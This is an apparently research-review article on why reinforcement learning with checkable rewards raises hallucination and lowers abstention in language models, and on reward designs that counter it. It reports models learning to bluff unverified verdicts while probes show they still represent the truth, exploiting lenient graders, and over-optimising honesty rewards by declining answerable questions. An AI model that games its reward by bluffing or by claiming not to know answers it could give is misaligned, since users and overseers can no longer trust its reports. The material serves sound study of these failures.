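The team then trained the model with GRPO on GSM8K, the set of school-level maths problems, which involves no tools. Both hallucination rates still rose during training. This is the tool experiment most relevant to ordinary RLVR, because practice at calling tools can't explain the increase. It also fits the findings on unanswerable maths problems, since in both cases a model that had practised only on tasks it could complete became less likely to say that it couldn't complete one.

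Two further comparisons in the paper are weaker. In one, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 hallucinated much more often than ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same size. With no tools available, for example, the rate was 96.3% for the distilled Llama 3.1 8B and 62.5% for the instruction-tuned one. But DeepSeek started from the Llama base model, not the instruction-tuned version, so this doesn't compare the same model before and after distillation.

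The other comparison used Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. All four rates were higher with thinking on, but three rose by only 4, 11 and 12 of the 296 requests. The only large increase was for Qwen3-8B with an irrelevant tool, from 36.2% to 56.8%.

Yin and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt reduced hallucination only marginally. Training on preferred and rejected answers reduced it substantially but made the model much less useful at its tasks.

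### Questions about facts

Most people who worry about hallucination mean a different kind of error, a false answer to a question that has a true one. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared twelve released reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA. They grouped the models by how their developers had trained them.

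| Accuracy, counterpart → reasoning model (%) | Training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, then RL | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | SFT, then RL | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | SFT, then RL | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT, then RL | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL only | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
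| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL only | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |

The five models trained by SFT alone also scored lower than their counterparts, by between 0.4 and 9.6 percentage points in average accuracy over the two tests. Yao and colleagues conclude that SFT followed by RL reduces hallucination, while either stage alone increases it.

The table doesn't support such a general conclusion. It compares all three RL-only models with the base models they started from, but doesn't do this for most of the full-pipeline models. DeepSeek-R1 is compared with DeepSeek-V3, a finished chat model, and Qwen3-32B is compared with the same model with thinking turned off. The full-pipeline models are also their developers' main products and were trained on much more than maths. About a quarter of the examples in R1's second SFT stage were not reasoning problems. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they compared released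 models without controlling for the training data, the number of updates or the settings.

Accuracy can also fall without an increase in false statements, because a model loses accuracy when it declines a question or never finishes its answer. Some of the RL-only models' failures were of this kind. When asked what a character says in an episode of *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated variations on one invented line until it reached its length limit, and gave no answer.

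Yao and colleagues call this pattern flaw repetition. The model appears to try several approaches, but each restates the same mistaken idea. They also describe a think–answer mismatch, in which the final answer contradicts the chain of thought. A distilled Qwen model reasoned its way to Freddie Keppard as the founder of the Red Hot Peppers, then named Fred Hager. (The researchers list Keppard as the correct answer, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.)

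Among DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on TriviaQA, 14.7% showed flaw repetition and 4.3% showed a mismatch. For GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both stages of training, the figures were 5.8% and 1.0%. The patterns are more common in the RL-only model, but they can't explain its whole decline. DeepMath-Zero got 65.6% of the questions wrong, so the two patterns affected at most about 12.5% of all questions. Even if it would otherwise have answered all of those correctly, more than seven points of its 20-point loss would remain.

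The amount of change in a model's weights does not predict the loss either. The average change from the base model's weights was nearly 300 times as large in GLM-4-Z1-32B as in DeepMath-Zero, yet GLM-4-Z1-32B's accuracy improved. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that weight change was a poor predictor of forgetting.

DeepSeek's checkpoints show more clearly what RL does within a full pipeline. R1's accuracy on SimpleQA rose during both RL stages and fell during the SFT stage between them, so RL after SFT can improve factual accuracy. The gain may come partly from recovering knowledge that SFT had made harder to use. The published accuracies also don't show how often the model declined to answer.

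However, Hu and colleagues report that Li and Ng (2025) found RL often raised hallucination even after SFT. The order of the stages is therefore unlikely to be the deciding factor. Differences in the training data and in what the reward covers could produce either result.

### Confidence and agreement

Yao and colleagues also tested calibration, since a wrong answer does less harm when the model is unsure of it. They asked each model the same TriviaQA question ten times, took its most common answer, and used the share of the ten responses that agreed with that answer as the model's confidence. They calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If 60% of the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right, the gap for those answers is 0.3.

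The error fell slightly for GLM-4-Z1-32B, from 0.146 in its base model to 0.12. It rose from about 0.11 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero, and from 0.11 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, one of the SFT-only models.

The higher calibration error after RL may reflect the loss of variety described earlier. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer six times out of ten and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. If RL makes its responses more uniform, it might give the same answer nine times out of ten and still be right 60% of the time. Its calibration error would rise from 0 to 0.3, although it would make no more mistakes than before.

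A model can also state how confident it is, and Yoon and colleagues argue in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (May 2025) that reasoning models do this better than ordinary models. This is compatible with the results above, because a model could give the same answer ten times and state each time that it is only 60% sure. Agreement between its samples would then overstate its confidence, but a user who read the stated figure would get an accurate warning.

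### Models that read images

Researchers can check a model's statements about an image against the image itself, which helps them distinguish misreading from a lack of knowledge. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that accepts images, with the original versions. All eight hallucinated more than the originals on five benchmarks of visual perception. In one case, a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four.

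Liu and colleagues found that models with 7 billion parameters did worse with SFT before RL than with RL alone, the reverse of what Yao and colleagues found. On a new benchmark with 500 perception questions, the four RL-only models scored between 60.3% and 63.3%, while the two that had SFT first scored 55.7% and 59.2%. The pattern did not hold among the three smaller models, where the one trained with both methods scored between the two RL-only models. The training sets also ranged from about 6,000 examples to over 150,000, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the type of data mattered more than the amount.

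The researchers looked for a cause in the models' attention, the weights that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. A reasoning model gave less weight to the image than its non-reasoning counterpart, and more to the instructions. When the researchers made it write a longer chain of thought, the weight on the image fell further. In one example, the model correctly said whether a picture contained a grey wall when its reasoning was the normal length, but got this wrong when they lengthened it.

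This explanation is plausible, since a longer chain of thought means more text competing with the image. But something else could cause both the drop in attention and the errors. The direct evidence on length is also more mixed than the paper's title suggests. As the researchers lengthened the chain, accuracy generally rose and then fell, and a model with an empty chain did worse than one that reasoned at its usual length. The best chain length was shorter for perception questions than for maths questions.

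### Longer thinking without further training

If longer thinking alone raised hallucination, developers could limit the length of the chain of thought when the model is in use, but that might not help if training had changed how readily the model guesses when unsure.

Kirichenko and colleagues interrupted s1.1's chain of thought at five points between 512 and 4,096 tokens and made it answer. With more thinking, it answered solvable problems more accurately. On unanswerable problems, it abstained about as often on one dataset of maths problems with missing information, and less often on UMWP. The R1-distilled Llama model behaved similarly, but OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its effort setting. Longer thinking can therefore further reduce abstention, though not in every model or on every test.

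The effect of thinking on Qwen3-32B depended on the test. Yao and colleagues found that turning thinking on raised the model's accuracy on TriviaQA by four percentage points, or about 700 of nearly 18,000 questions. Yin and colleagues found that it slightly raised the rate at which the same model invented or misused tools. Thinking may help a model recall a fact it has learned, but also give it more chances to reach an unsupported answer when it has no fact to recall.

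More thinking doesn't reliably improve factual accuracy, though. Hu and colleagues cite a September 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found no consistent improvement. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, describes research in which both accuracy and hallucination rose and fell as the thinking budget grew. It attributes such results partly to changes in how often the model attempted an answer.

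A model that attempts more questions can give more right answers and more wrong ones, as in the comparison of o1 and o3. The extra thinking would then look helpful in a study that reported only accuracy but harmful in one that reported only false answers.

The survey also covers work on a single fixed model. Extra thinking improved the model's recall overall, but chains of thought that contained a wrong fact ended in wrong answers more often. Yu and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the wrong facts caused the wrong answers. The researchers only observed the wrong facts, and a hard question could produce both.

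### From small open models to frontier systems

Yu and colleagues searched 58 sources and found no clear case in which one change, with everything else held fixed, made a model better at reasoning and less reliable about facts. Their survey covers work available up to the end of August 2026, including research published after the experiments described above.

Their criterion is strict, and they don't treat the result as evidence that no harm occurs. A study has to measure reasoning and factual reliability separately and isolate a single cause. The comparisons by Yao and colleagues fail because data, reward and algorithm all vary together. Experiments on abstention and invented tools measure real failures, but a model that answers an impossible maths problem hasn't necessarily become less accurate on questions that have answers. (The survey is an unpublished manuscript, and other reviewers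 might draw the line elsewhere.)

The loss of abstention is much better supported. It appeared with two RL algorithms, in both Qwen and Llama models, under strict and lenient scoring, and in requests for missing tools as well as maths. Making a model larger probably isn't enough to prevent it, since Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference in average abstention between Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

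The size of the effect in frontier models is less certain. In the most tightly controlled experiments, researchers trained small models on a single kind of task, using problems that were nearly all solvable. Frontier developers combine many kinds of data and can add unanswerable problems. Their choices probably matter a great deal, since hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience vary widely among frontier reasoning models.

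The synthetic questions also differ from those that frontier models get wrong. A problem about erased numbers is unanswerable because its text leaves out necessary information, which a careful reader can notice without special knowledge. A question about an obscure person's birthplace is complete, but the model has to judge whether it has learned the answer. Training on the first kind might improve how a model handles the second, but the experiment that came closest to testing this didn't include answerable factual questions.

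Using RL only on solvable problems should therefore make a model of any size abstain less. We can't predict from these experiments whether a frontier model with an undisclosed mixture of training data will have a high or low hallucination rate.

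## Why would a reward for correct answers teach a model to guess?

The usual reward for checkable answers is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability q of answering a question correctly, an attempt earns q on average, so guessing earns more than abstaining whenever q is above zero. A model that picks birthdays at random will be right about once in 365 tries. Over 365,000 questions about strangers' birthdays, it will earn about 1,000 points and make about 364,000 false statements, while a model that always answers "I don't know" will earn nothing.

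So guessing maximises the reward, but training won't necessarily teach a model to guess. The training algorithm raises the probability of some sampled responses and lowers that of others; the model doesn't calculate expected rewards and choose the best policy. The incentive therefore matters only if these updates favour guessing.

### What one update favours

Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a question. Two are correct, four are wrong and two are "I don't know". If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each of the other six responses gets −0.25. (Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which changes the sizes but not the signs.) "I don't know" therefore gets the same advantage as a wrong answer.

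Guessing becomes more common because the six attempts have a combined advantage of +0.5 and the two abstentions have −0.5. Attempts earned more on average than abstentions, so the update makes attempting an answer more likely, even though it makes each wrong answer less likely.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive a general rule for two competing kinds of response. If h is the share of responses that are attempts, the average push toward attempting is proportional to

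h(1 − h) × (average reward for attempting − average reward for abstaining).

The push towards guessing disappears if the model always attempts an answer, because there are no abstentions to compare with. A model that abstains 2% of the time includes an abstention in only about 15% of groups of eight responses, so most updates won't change its tendency to abstain.

A question also produces no update if all eight responses fail, because errors and abstentions then earn the same reward. This is a problem for the simple account, because abstention matters most on hopeless questions. A model can lose the habit of abstaining on them only through spillover, when updates on questions it sometimes gets right change its behaviour on others. Spillover does happen, since the models that Shi, Zhao and Song trained only on solvable problems became less likely to refuse unanswerable ones.

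### Charging for errors

A penalty for wrong answers can reverse the incentive. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech propose choosing a confidence target t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. An attempt then earns

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero only when q is greater than t. Targets of 50%, 75% and 90% need penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but that is the penalty for a target of two thirds.)

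With a penalty of 1, the mean reward in the group of eight falls to −0.25. Correct answers get an advantage of +1.25, errors −0.75 and abstentions +0.25. The attempts have a combined advantage of −0.5 because only a third succeeded, below the target of a half. The penalty also creates a training signal on hopeless questions. If six responses are wrong and two are abstentions, each abstention gets +0.75 and each error −0.25.

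Standard GRPO can undo part of this, according to work by Che and colleagues (2026) that Bottman and Oblomkov describe. Suppose the model abstains in seven responses and attempts an answer in one, and a wrong answer loses 9 points. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the attempt gets +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong. The figures would be the same with a penalty of 1 or 100. Training therefore favours attempting an answer at any accuracy above 50%, although the developer intended a threshold of 90%.

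The OpenAI paper proposes its penalties mainly for benchmarks, with a confidence target stated in each question's instructions. If the penalty is hidden, no single model can do best on every test, since one that answers only when it is at least 70% confident will guess too much under some penalties and abstain too much under others. If the instructions state the penalty, one model can adjust to each test. The paper calls this behavioural calibration. Evaluators can check this from accuracy and error rates at different targets, without asking the model for a numerical confidence.

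### OpenAI's theory of where the errors come from

The same paper explains why a model makes false statements before any reinforcement learning. Pretraining teaches a base model to match the distribution of its training text. Kalai and his co-authors compare this with a simpler task, deciding whether a statement is valid. The test statements are half true ones from the training distribution and half random errors. A base model can do this task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The paper proves that

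error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the probability the model gives to the statements above the cutoff and the probability the training distribution gives them. δ should be small after pretraining, since otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its fit to the text. If no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, the classifier will be wrong almost half the time, and almost everything the model writes about those birthdays will be false.

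The share of facts that appear only once in the training data gives a rough measure of the problem. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of a sample seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. The OpenAI paper estimates that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact theorem subtracts several correction terms, so even for a perfectly calibrated model the guaranteed minimum would be lower, at about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with a hundred million.

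These bounds apply to base models, and later training can bring error rates below them. A program that looks up a fixed set of answers and otherwise prints "I don't know" makes no such errors, though it is a poor model of ordinary text. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, said in a talk that training after pretraining could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models keep guessing because developers optimise for benchmarks that reward it. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine graded answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. The paper argues that adding a few hallucination tests won't change much if a model that always guesses still scores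 best on the main benchmarks.

The paper's mathematics is sound within its scope, but its claim about benchmarks is a hypothesis about how developers behave. A benchmark score doesn't change a model's weights unless someone uses it to choose data, rewards or checkpoints. OpenAI acknowledges in its own summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The paper reports no experiment in which developers changed the scoring and hallucination fell. The connection is much more direct in RLVR, because the training reward itself scores answers in the same way as the benchmarks that the paper criticises.

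The paper's evidence from a trained model is also limited. It reprints calibration plots for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. GPT-4 was not a reasoning model. The four options also didn't include "I don't know", so the plots don't show whether reinforcement learning made the model less likely to abstain.

Other objections concern what counts as a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) builds on an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala but points out that it has no notion of truth beyond the training distribution. Under that theory, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it made a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper largely avoids this problem by defining errors as plausible falsehoods. It acknowledges another simplification, in that it treats a biography with one false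 date the same as one with twenty.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, whose title emphasises benchmarks, in Nature in May 2026. Testing the incentive itself requires varying the reward and training a model under each version.

### A race between bluffing and trying

Bottman and Oblomkov did this with small open models. In one task, a model had to say whether a Python function was correct. If it answered "buggy", it also had to give an input on which the function failed, and a program checked that input. If it answered "correct", it received the reward without any check. The researchers had tests that could expose every buggy function, but they did not use them to set the reward, so that the bugs would stand in for ones that ordinary tests miss.

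The reward was b for "correct", r for "buggy" with a valid counterexample, and 0 otherwise. On a buggy function, the false answer "correct" therefore earns b for certain. If a fraction p of the model's counterexamples are valid, an honest attempt earns pr on average. The updates should favour honesty when

pr/b > 1.

This is the earlier comparison between guessing and abstaining, except that the safe response is now a bluff instead of "I don't know".

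The main experiments used Datalog, a simple logic language. Each problem lists facts and rules, and the model must decide whether a goal follows from them. A proof certifies that it does, and a complete list of everything that follows certifies that it doesn't. Bottman and Oblomkov gave a reward of 0.6 for answering "derivable" without a proof, to imitate the unchecked "correct" in the coding task. In another version, they rewarded only valid certificates, and the model stayed 90% to 99.5% honest throughout.

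Honesty here means the share of underivable problems or buggy functions on which the model gives the true verdict. A run survived if honesty was at least 60% at the last evaluation, and collapsed if it was 20% or less. The table includes only values of pr/b at which every run collapsed or every run survived, and shows the ones closest to the threshold. These values use p as measured before RL.

| Task and starting model | p | Every run collapsed at | Every run survived at |
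|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same model after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same model after extra training | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Abstention on school-level maths | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. That is a good result for a formula with no fitted constants, but it is rough, because some of the gaps between collapse and survival are wide and most of their endpoints come from a single run.

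The runs that recovered just below 1 are more informative. On the easier Datalog task at 0.95, r was 0.737, so an honest attempt initially earned about 0.57 on average and a bluff earned 0.6. Honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in all four runs. But because the checker rewarded only valid certificates, the model's success rate at writing them rose to 86–87%, raising the average reward for an honest attempt to about 0.64. Honesty then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, because the model has to improve before bluffs replace its honest attempts.

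A control experiment tested the explanation with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the starting success rate, whether or not the certificate was valid. The average reward was the same at first, but the model gained nothing by improving. All four lottery runs at 0.95 collapsed. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checker runs survived and two were undecided. This is strong evidence that the check itself made recovery possible.

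The researchers also recorded a prediction for the harder Datalog task at 0.92 before running it. Under their model of the race, each run with a checker had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving within 160 steps. None of the three survived, although they ended at 20% to 47% honest, compared with at most 0.2% for the lottery runs.

### Why paying more for honesty can backfire

The simple comparison leaves out the correct functions, on which "correct" is the right answer. Training on those also makes "correct" more likely on buggy functions. Bottman and Oblomkov add this effect to the condition, so that honesty rises at a given step when

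p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c)/(W_t × b).

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted toward functions on which the model still gives both verdicts. W_t and W_o are the sums of h(1 − h) over buggy and correct functions respectively, where h is the probability that the model answers "buggy". The value c is the reward the model loses by calling a correct function buggy. The coupling s compares how much an update on correct functions shifts the verdict on buggy functions with how much an update on buggy functions shifts it.

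For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the two sums were nearly equal, c equalled b, and s was 0.89. That gives κ ≈ 0.92, so pr/b has to exceed about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the start. When pr/b was 1.25, the model's detection of buggy functions fell from 66% to 0% within 30 steps, then recovered to 39% by step 100, once the correct functions had largely stopped producing updates.

Training on buggy functions alone removed the dip, and the model detected 92% of them after ten steps. But by step 30 it called every correct function buggy too. This resembles what happens when a developer trains only on solvable maths problems. In both cases, one kind of response always pays better in training, and the model comes to use it where it is wrong. The measured coupling makes spillover plausible as the cause of lost abstention, since a value near 1 means that an update moves the verdict on both kinds of item by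 nearly the same amount. (The researchers measured it on code and Datalog verdicts, not on answerable and unanswerable questions.)

A large reward for honest verdicts had a similar effect even when the training set contained both kinds of function.

| After 100 steps of RL (%) | Buggy functions detected | Correct functions called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B before RL | 66 | 80 |
| pr/b = 2 | 74 | 79 |
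| pr/b = 3 | 93 | 45 |
| Phi-3.5-mini before RL | 65 | 74 |
| pr/b = 2 | 66 | 78 |
| pr/b = 3 | 87 | 52 |

With equal numbers of buggy and correct functions, the Qwen model's overall accuracy would be 73% before RL, 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. The measured couplings implied that over-rewarding would start to do harm at a ratio of about 2.15 to 2.2, between the two tested. Each figure comes from one run, but both models behaved the same way. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a similar result from Cheng and colleagues (2026), who used RL to discourage a model from agreeing with false mathematical statements. The share of true statements that the model called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%.

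A developer may still want to end with a low payoff ratio. The researchers suggest starting with one high enough that pr/b is above 1, then cutting it once the model's success rate has improved enough to satisfy the condition at the lower ratio. On the harder Datalog task, they first trained a model with rewards for valid certificates only, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. They then switched to the ratio at which the original model had failed. In three runs, honesty never fell below 67% and ended at 78% to 82%. All three runs started from the same improved model, so they are less independent than three repetitions of the full schedule.

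### When "I don't know" is the safe answer

The abstention experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* bears most directly on guessing. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of λ for an error. Adding λ to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged and puts the problem in the earlier form, with b = λ and r = 1 + λ. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the predicted threshold was a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. Above that, abstaining earns more reward on average at first. If the model collapses into always abstaining, it is therefore claiming not to know answers it could have given.

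| Penalty for an error | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstentions after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

The model had abstained on 2% of problems before RL. With a penalty of 2.93, it started slightly below the required accuracy of about 75% but passed it within 40 steps, so it kept answering. With a penalty of 9.38, its accuracy on the problems it attempted reached only 77% to 80%, and it eventually stopped answering, even on problems it had solved eight times out of eight before training.

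So the penalty acted more like a single switch than a confidence threshold for each problem. In theory, a model should answer the problems it will probably get right and decline the others. At a penalty of 2.93, the model did distinguish between them, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight and on 1% of the rest. But at the lower penalties it still answered most of the problems it should have declined, and at the highest it answered almost no problems at all. The highest penalty is close to the 9 points the OpenAI paper lists for a 90% confidence target. A penalty that large may work well in a benchmark but badly in the reward for a weak model early in training.

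All of these runs used models with at most 3.8 billion parameters and lasted no more than 200 steps. They also left out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that including it would lower the threshold on the easier Datalog task from a pr/b of about 1 to 0.77, but they didn't train a model that way. The exact thresholds may therefore not carry over to other training set-ups.

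### Does a bluffing model still represent the truth?

A model that calls every problem derivable might have lost the ability to tell which ones are. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They fitted the probe before RL, when it distinguished derivable from underivable problems with 99% accuracy, and then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed on the easier Datalog task.

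The probe scored a random derivable problem higher than a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time, so the information was still there. However, the scores of underivable problems had risen so far that the probe's original cutoff classified 55% to 98% of them as derivable, in line with the models' answers. In the runs where the model ended up honest, the original cutoff was still at least 91% accurate.

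RL had therefore changed the verdict without erasing the distinction behind it, so the researchers call the behaviour bluffing. The word fits only in a limited sense, because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use when it answers, and nothing here shows an intention to deceive. The task is also artificial, since it has a clear true or false verdict and the researchers had specifically prepared the model for it. A model that invents a stranger's birthday may never have represented the correct date, though it might still represent that it lacks the answer.

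### Other possible causes

A reasoning model could also produce more false statements for reasons unrelated to a reward for guessing. The simplest is that it makes more claims, which is how OpenAI described o3. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with thirty has a 79% chance. There seems to be no controlled test of whether RL increases errors in this way. Such a test would compare models before and after training, and count errors per claim as well as per answer.

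Errors could also build up during long reasoning, as they do over the moves of a long puzzle, but the studies that link wrong facts in a chain of reasoning to wrong answers are only observational. Longer reasoning can also remove errors. The OpenAI paper reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Compounding errors would make a model wrong more often as its chains grew longer, even if it was as willing to abstain as before, whereas an incentive to guess would make it abstain less, even after a short chain.

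A third explanation is that reasoning training erodes earlier training in abstention. Most chat models have had some training in saying "I don't know", and a long run of training on maths problems might overwrite it even if the reward never favoured guessing. Partial evidence for this is that abstention also falls after some SFT, which uses no reward. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a 2026 paper, *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, which found that SFT made models worse at saying "I don't know", although probes could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions.

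Erosion through lack of practice can't fully explain the guessing, because in the abstention experiment only the penalty changed, and final abstention rates ranged from 1% to over 99%. But that model rarely abstained before training, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly an ordinary reward would remove an established habit. Adding unanswerable problems to RL restores refusals, which fits both explanations because it changes which answers are rewarded and also gives the model practice at refusing. To test the explanations separately, researchers could train three copies of a model that abstains readily on the same solvable problems, one with the ordinary reward, one with an error penalty and one with random rewards.

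Lenient judges are another possible cause. A language model that grades answers may accept a confident falsehood, and the OpenAI paper warns of this for four of its ten benchmarks. In training, such leniency would explain guessing without any spillover. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers. If a model guesses eight times on a question it has no chance of getting right, there is a 57% chance that at least one guess earns a reward, and the update then reinforces an invented answer. Any "I don't know" in the same group as a rewarded guess gets a negative advantage.

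Researchers have tested faulty graders directly, as in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, though mostly on tasks where they could measure correctness exactly. Bottman and Oblomkov also describe an analysis by Rad and colleagues (2026), in which a noisy grader reverses learning if it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. A much smaller fault would discourage abstention, because "I don't know" gets no reward, while an invented answer gets some on average if the grader accepts it even occasionally. The missing experiment would train the same model on factual questions twice, once with an exact check and once with a lenient judge.

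## Can training lower hallucination without losing reasoning ability?

Training can lower hallucination in small open models without weakening their reasoning, at least on tasks similar to the training tasks. Several teams have reduced false answers by changing what reinforcement learning (RL) rewards, while accuracy on maths or reading questions held steady or rose. But a reward for avoiding hallucination is also a proxy, and models can over-optimise it by declining questions they would have got right or by writing answers so short that little in them could be wrong.

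### Scoring abstentions differently from errors

The simplest remedy is to stop scoring "I don't know" as a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This sets a confidence target of 50%, meaning that answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

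Abstention quickly fell to almost zero in the runs with the ordinary reward, but with the three-way reward the model kept abstaining on some questions. As training went on, abstention became less common when a group of sampled responses included at least one correct answer and more common when the reward favoured abstaining, so the model was learning something about when to abstain.

In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) compared this reward with several others. They trained two models on questions that require combining facts from supplied documents. Some questions lacked a necessary document, and for those "I don't know" counted as correct. The table gives shares of all questions, averaged over three test sets.

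| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: correct (%) | False (%) | Wrongly declined (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: correct (%) | False (%) | Wrongly declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 30.4 | 7.3 | 67.8 | 16.2 | 16.0 |
| SFT that teaches refusal (CRaFT) | 57.1 | 10.4 | 32.5 | 58.0 | 8.8 | 33.2 |
| GRPO, ordinary reward | 80.7 | 16.1 | 3.2 | 82.8 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| GRPO, three-way reward | 81.2 | 13.1 | 5.7 | 82.2 | 9.3 | 8.5 |
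| FaithRL | 84.3 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 82.4 | 7.3 | 10.3 |

Compared with ordinary GRPO, the three-way reward cut false answers by about a fifth in Llama and a third in Qwen, with almost no change in correct answers. Ordinary GRPO also produced fewer false answers than no training. The training included unanswerable questions and rewarded the model for declining them, so this result is consistent with the earlier finding that RL makes models stop abstaining. Adding 10% unanswerable maths problems had a similar effect in the experiment by Shi, Zhao and Song.

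In the SFT row, false answers fell to around 10%, but the models over-abstained, wrongly declining about a third of all questions. Gui and colleagues point out that a developer who only minimised false answers would push a model towards declining everything.

Their own method, FaithRL, sets the penalty from the model's starting performance. If the untrained model answers a share x of questions correctly and a share y falsely, a correct answer earns y, a wrong refusal earns 0 and a false answer loses x. Answering pays when the chance of being right is above

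x / (x + y),

which is the model's original accuracy on the questions it didn't wrongly decline. On MuSiQue, the dataset that supplied the training questions, Llama started with 54.1% correct and 32.8% false, which gives a threshold of 62%. Qwen started with 59.2% and 16.3%, which gives 78%. A model that starts out more accurate therefore has to be surer before it answers.

Gui and colleagues rank methods by a "truthful helpfulness score", and their own method, FaithRL, leads by a wide margin. FaithRL's reward is proportional to that score, so the ranking favours it. Its advantage over the three-way reward is smaller in the table's raw rates, especially for Qwen.

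### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state a confidence q between 0 and 1 alongside each answer. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from what happened.

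A wrong answer scores −0.81 if the model states 90% confidence and −0.25 if it states 50%. A correct answer scores 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.75 at 50%. A model that is right half the time therefore averages 0.09 by claiming 90% and 0.25 by claiming 50%, so overconfidence lowers its average reward. In general, the model maximises its average reward by stating its true chance p of being right, which gives an average of p². Since p² rises with p, the model still gains by answering correctly more often.

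Other scoring rules also reward honest confidence but can ruin accuracy. Damani and colleagues compared the Brier score with a logarithmic score on a toy prediction task that included an invalid option, which was always wrong. With the logarithmic score, the model learned to choose the invalid option and state 0% confidence nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy. With the Brier score, it reached 34.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.02.

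The collapse happens because a deliberate error can score higher than an honest guess. If the penalty is a natural logarithm, a model that is right 34.4% of the time and reports 34.4% confidence averages about −0.30, while a deliberate error at zero confidence scores 0. Under the Brier version, the honest guess averages about +0.12.

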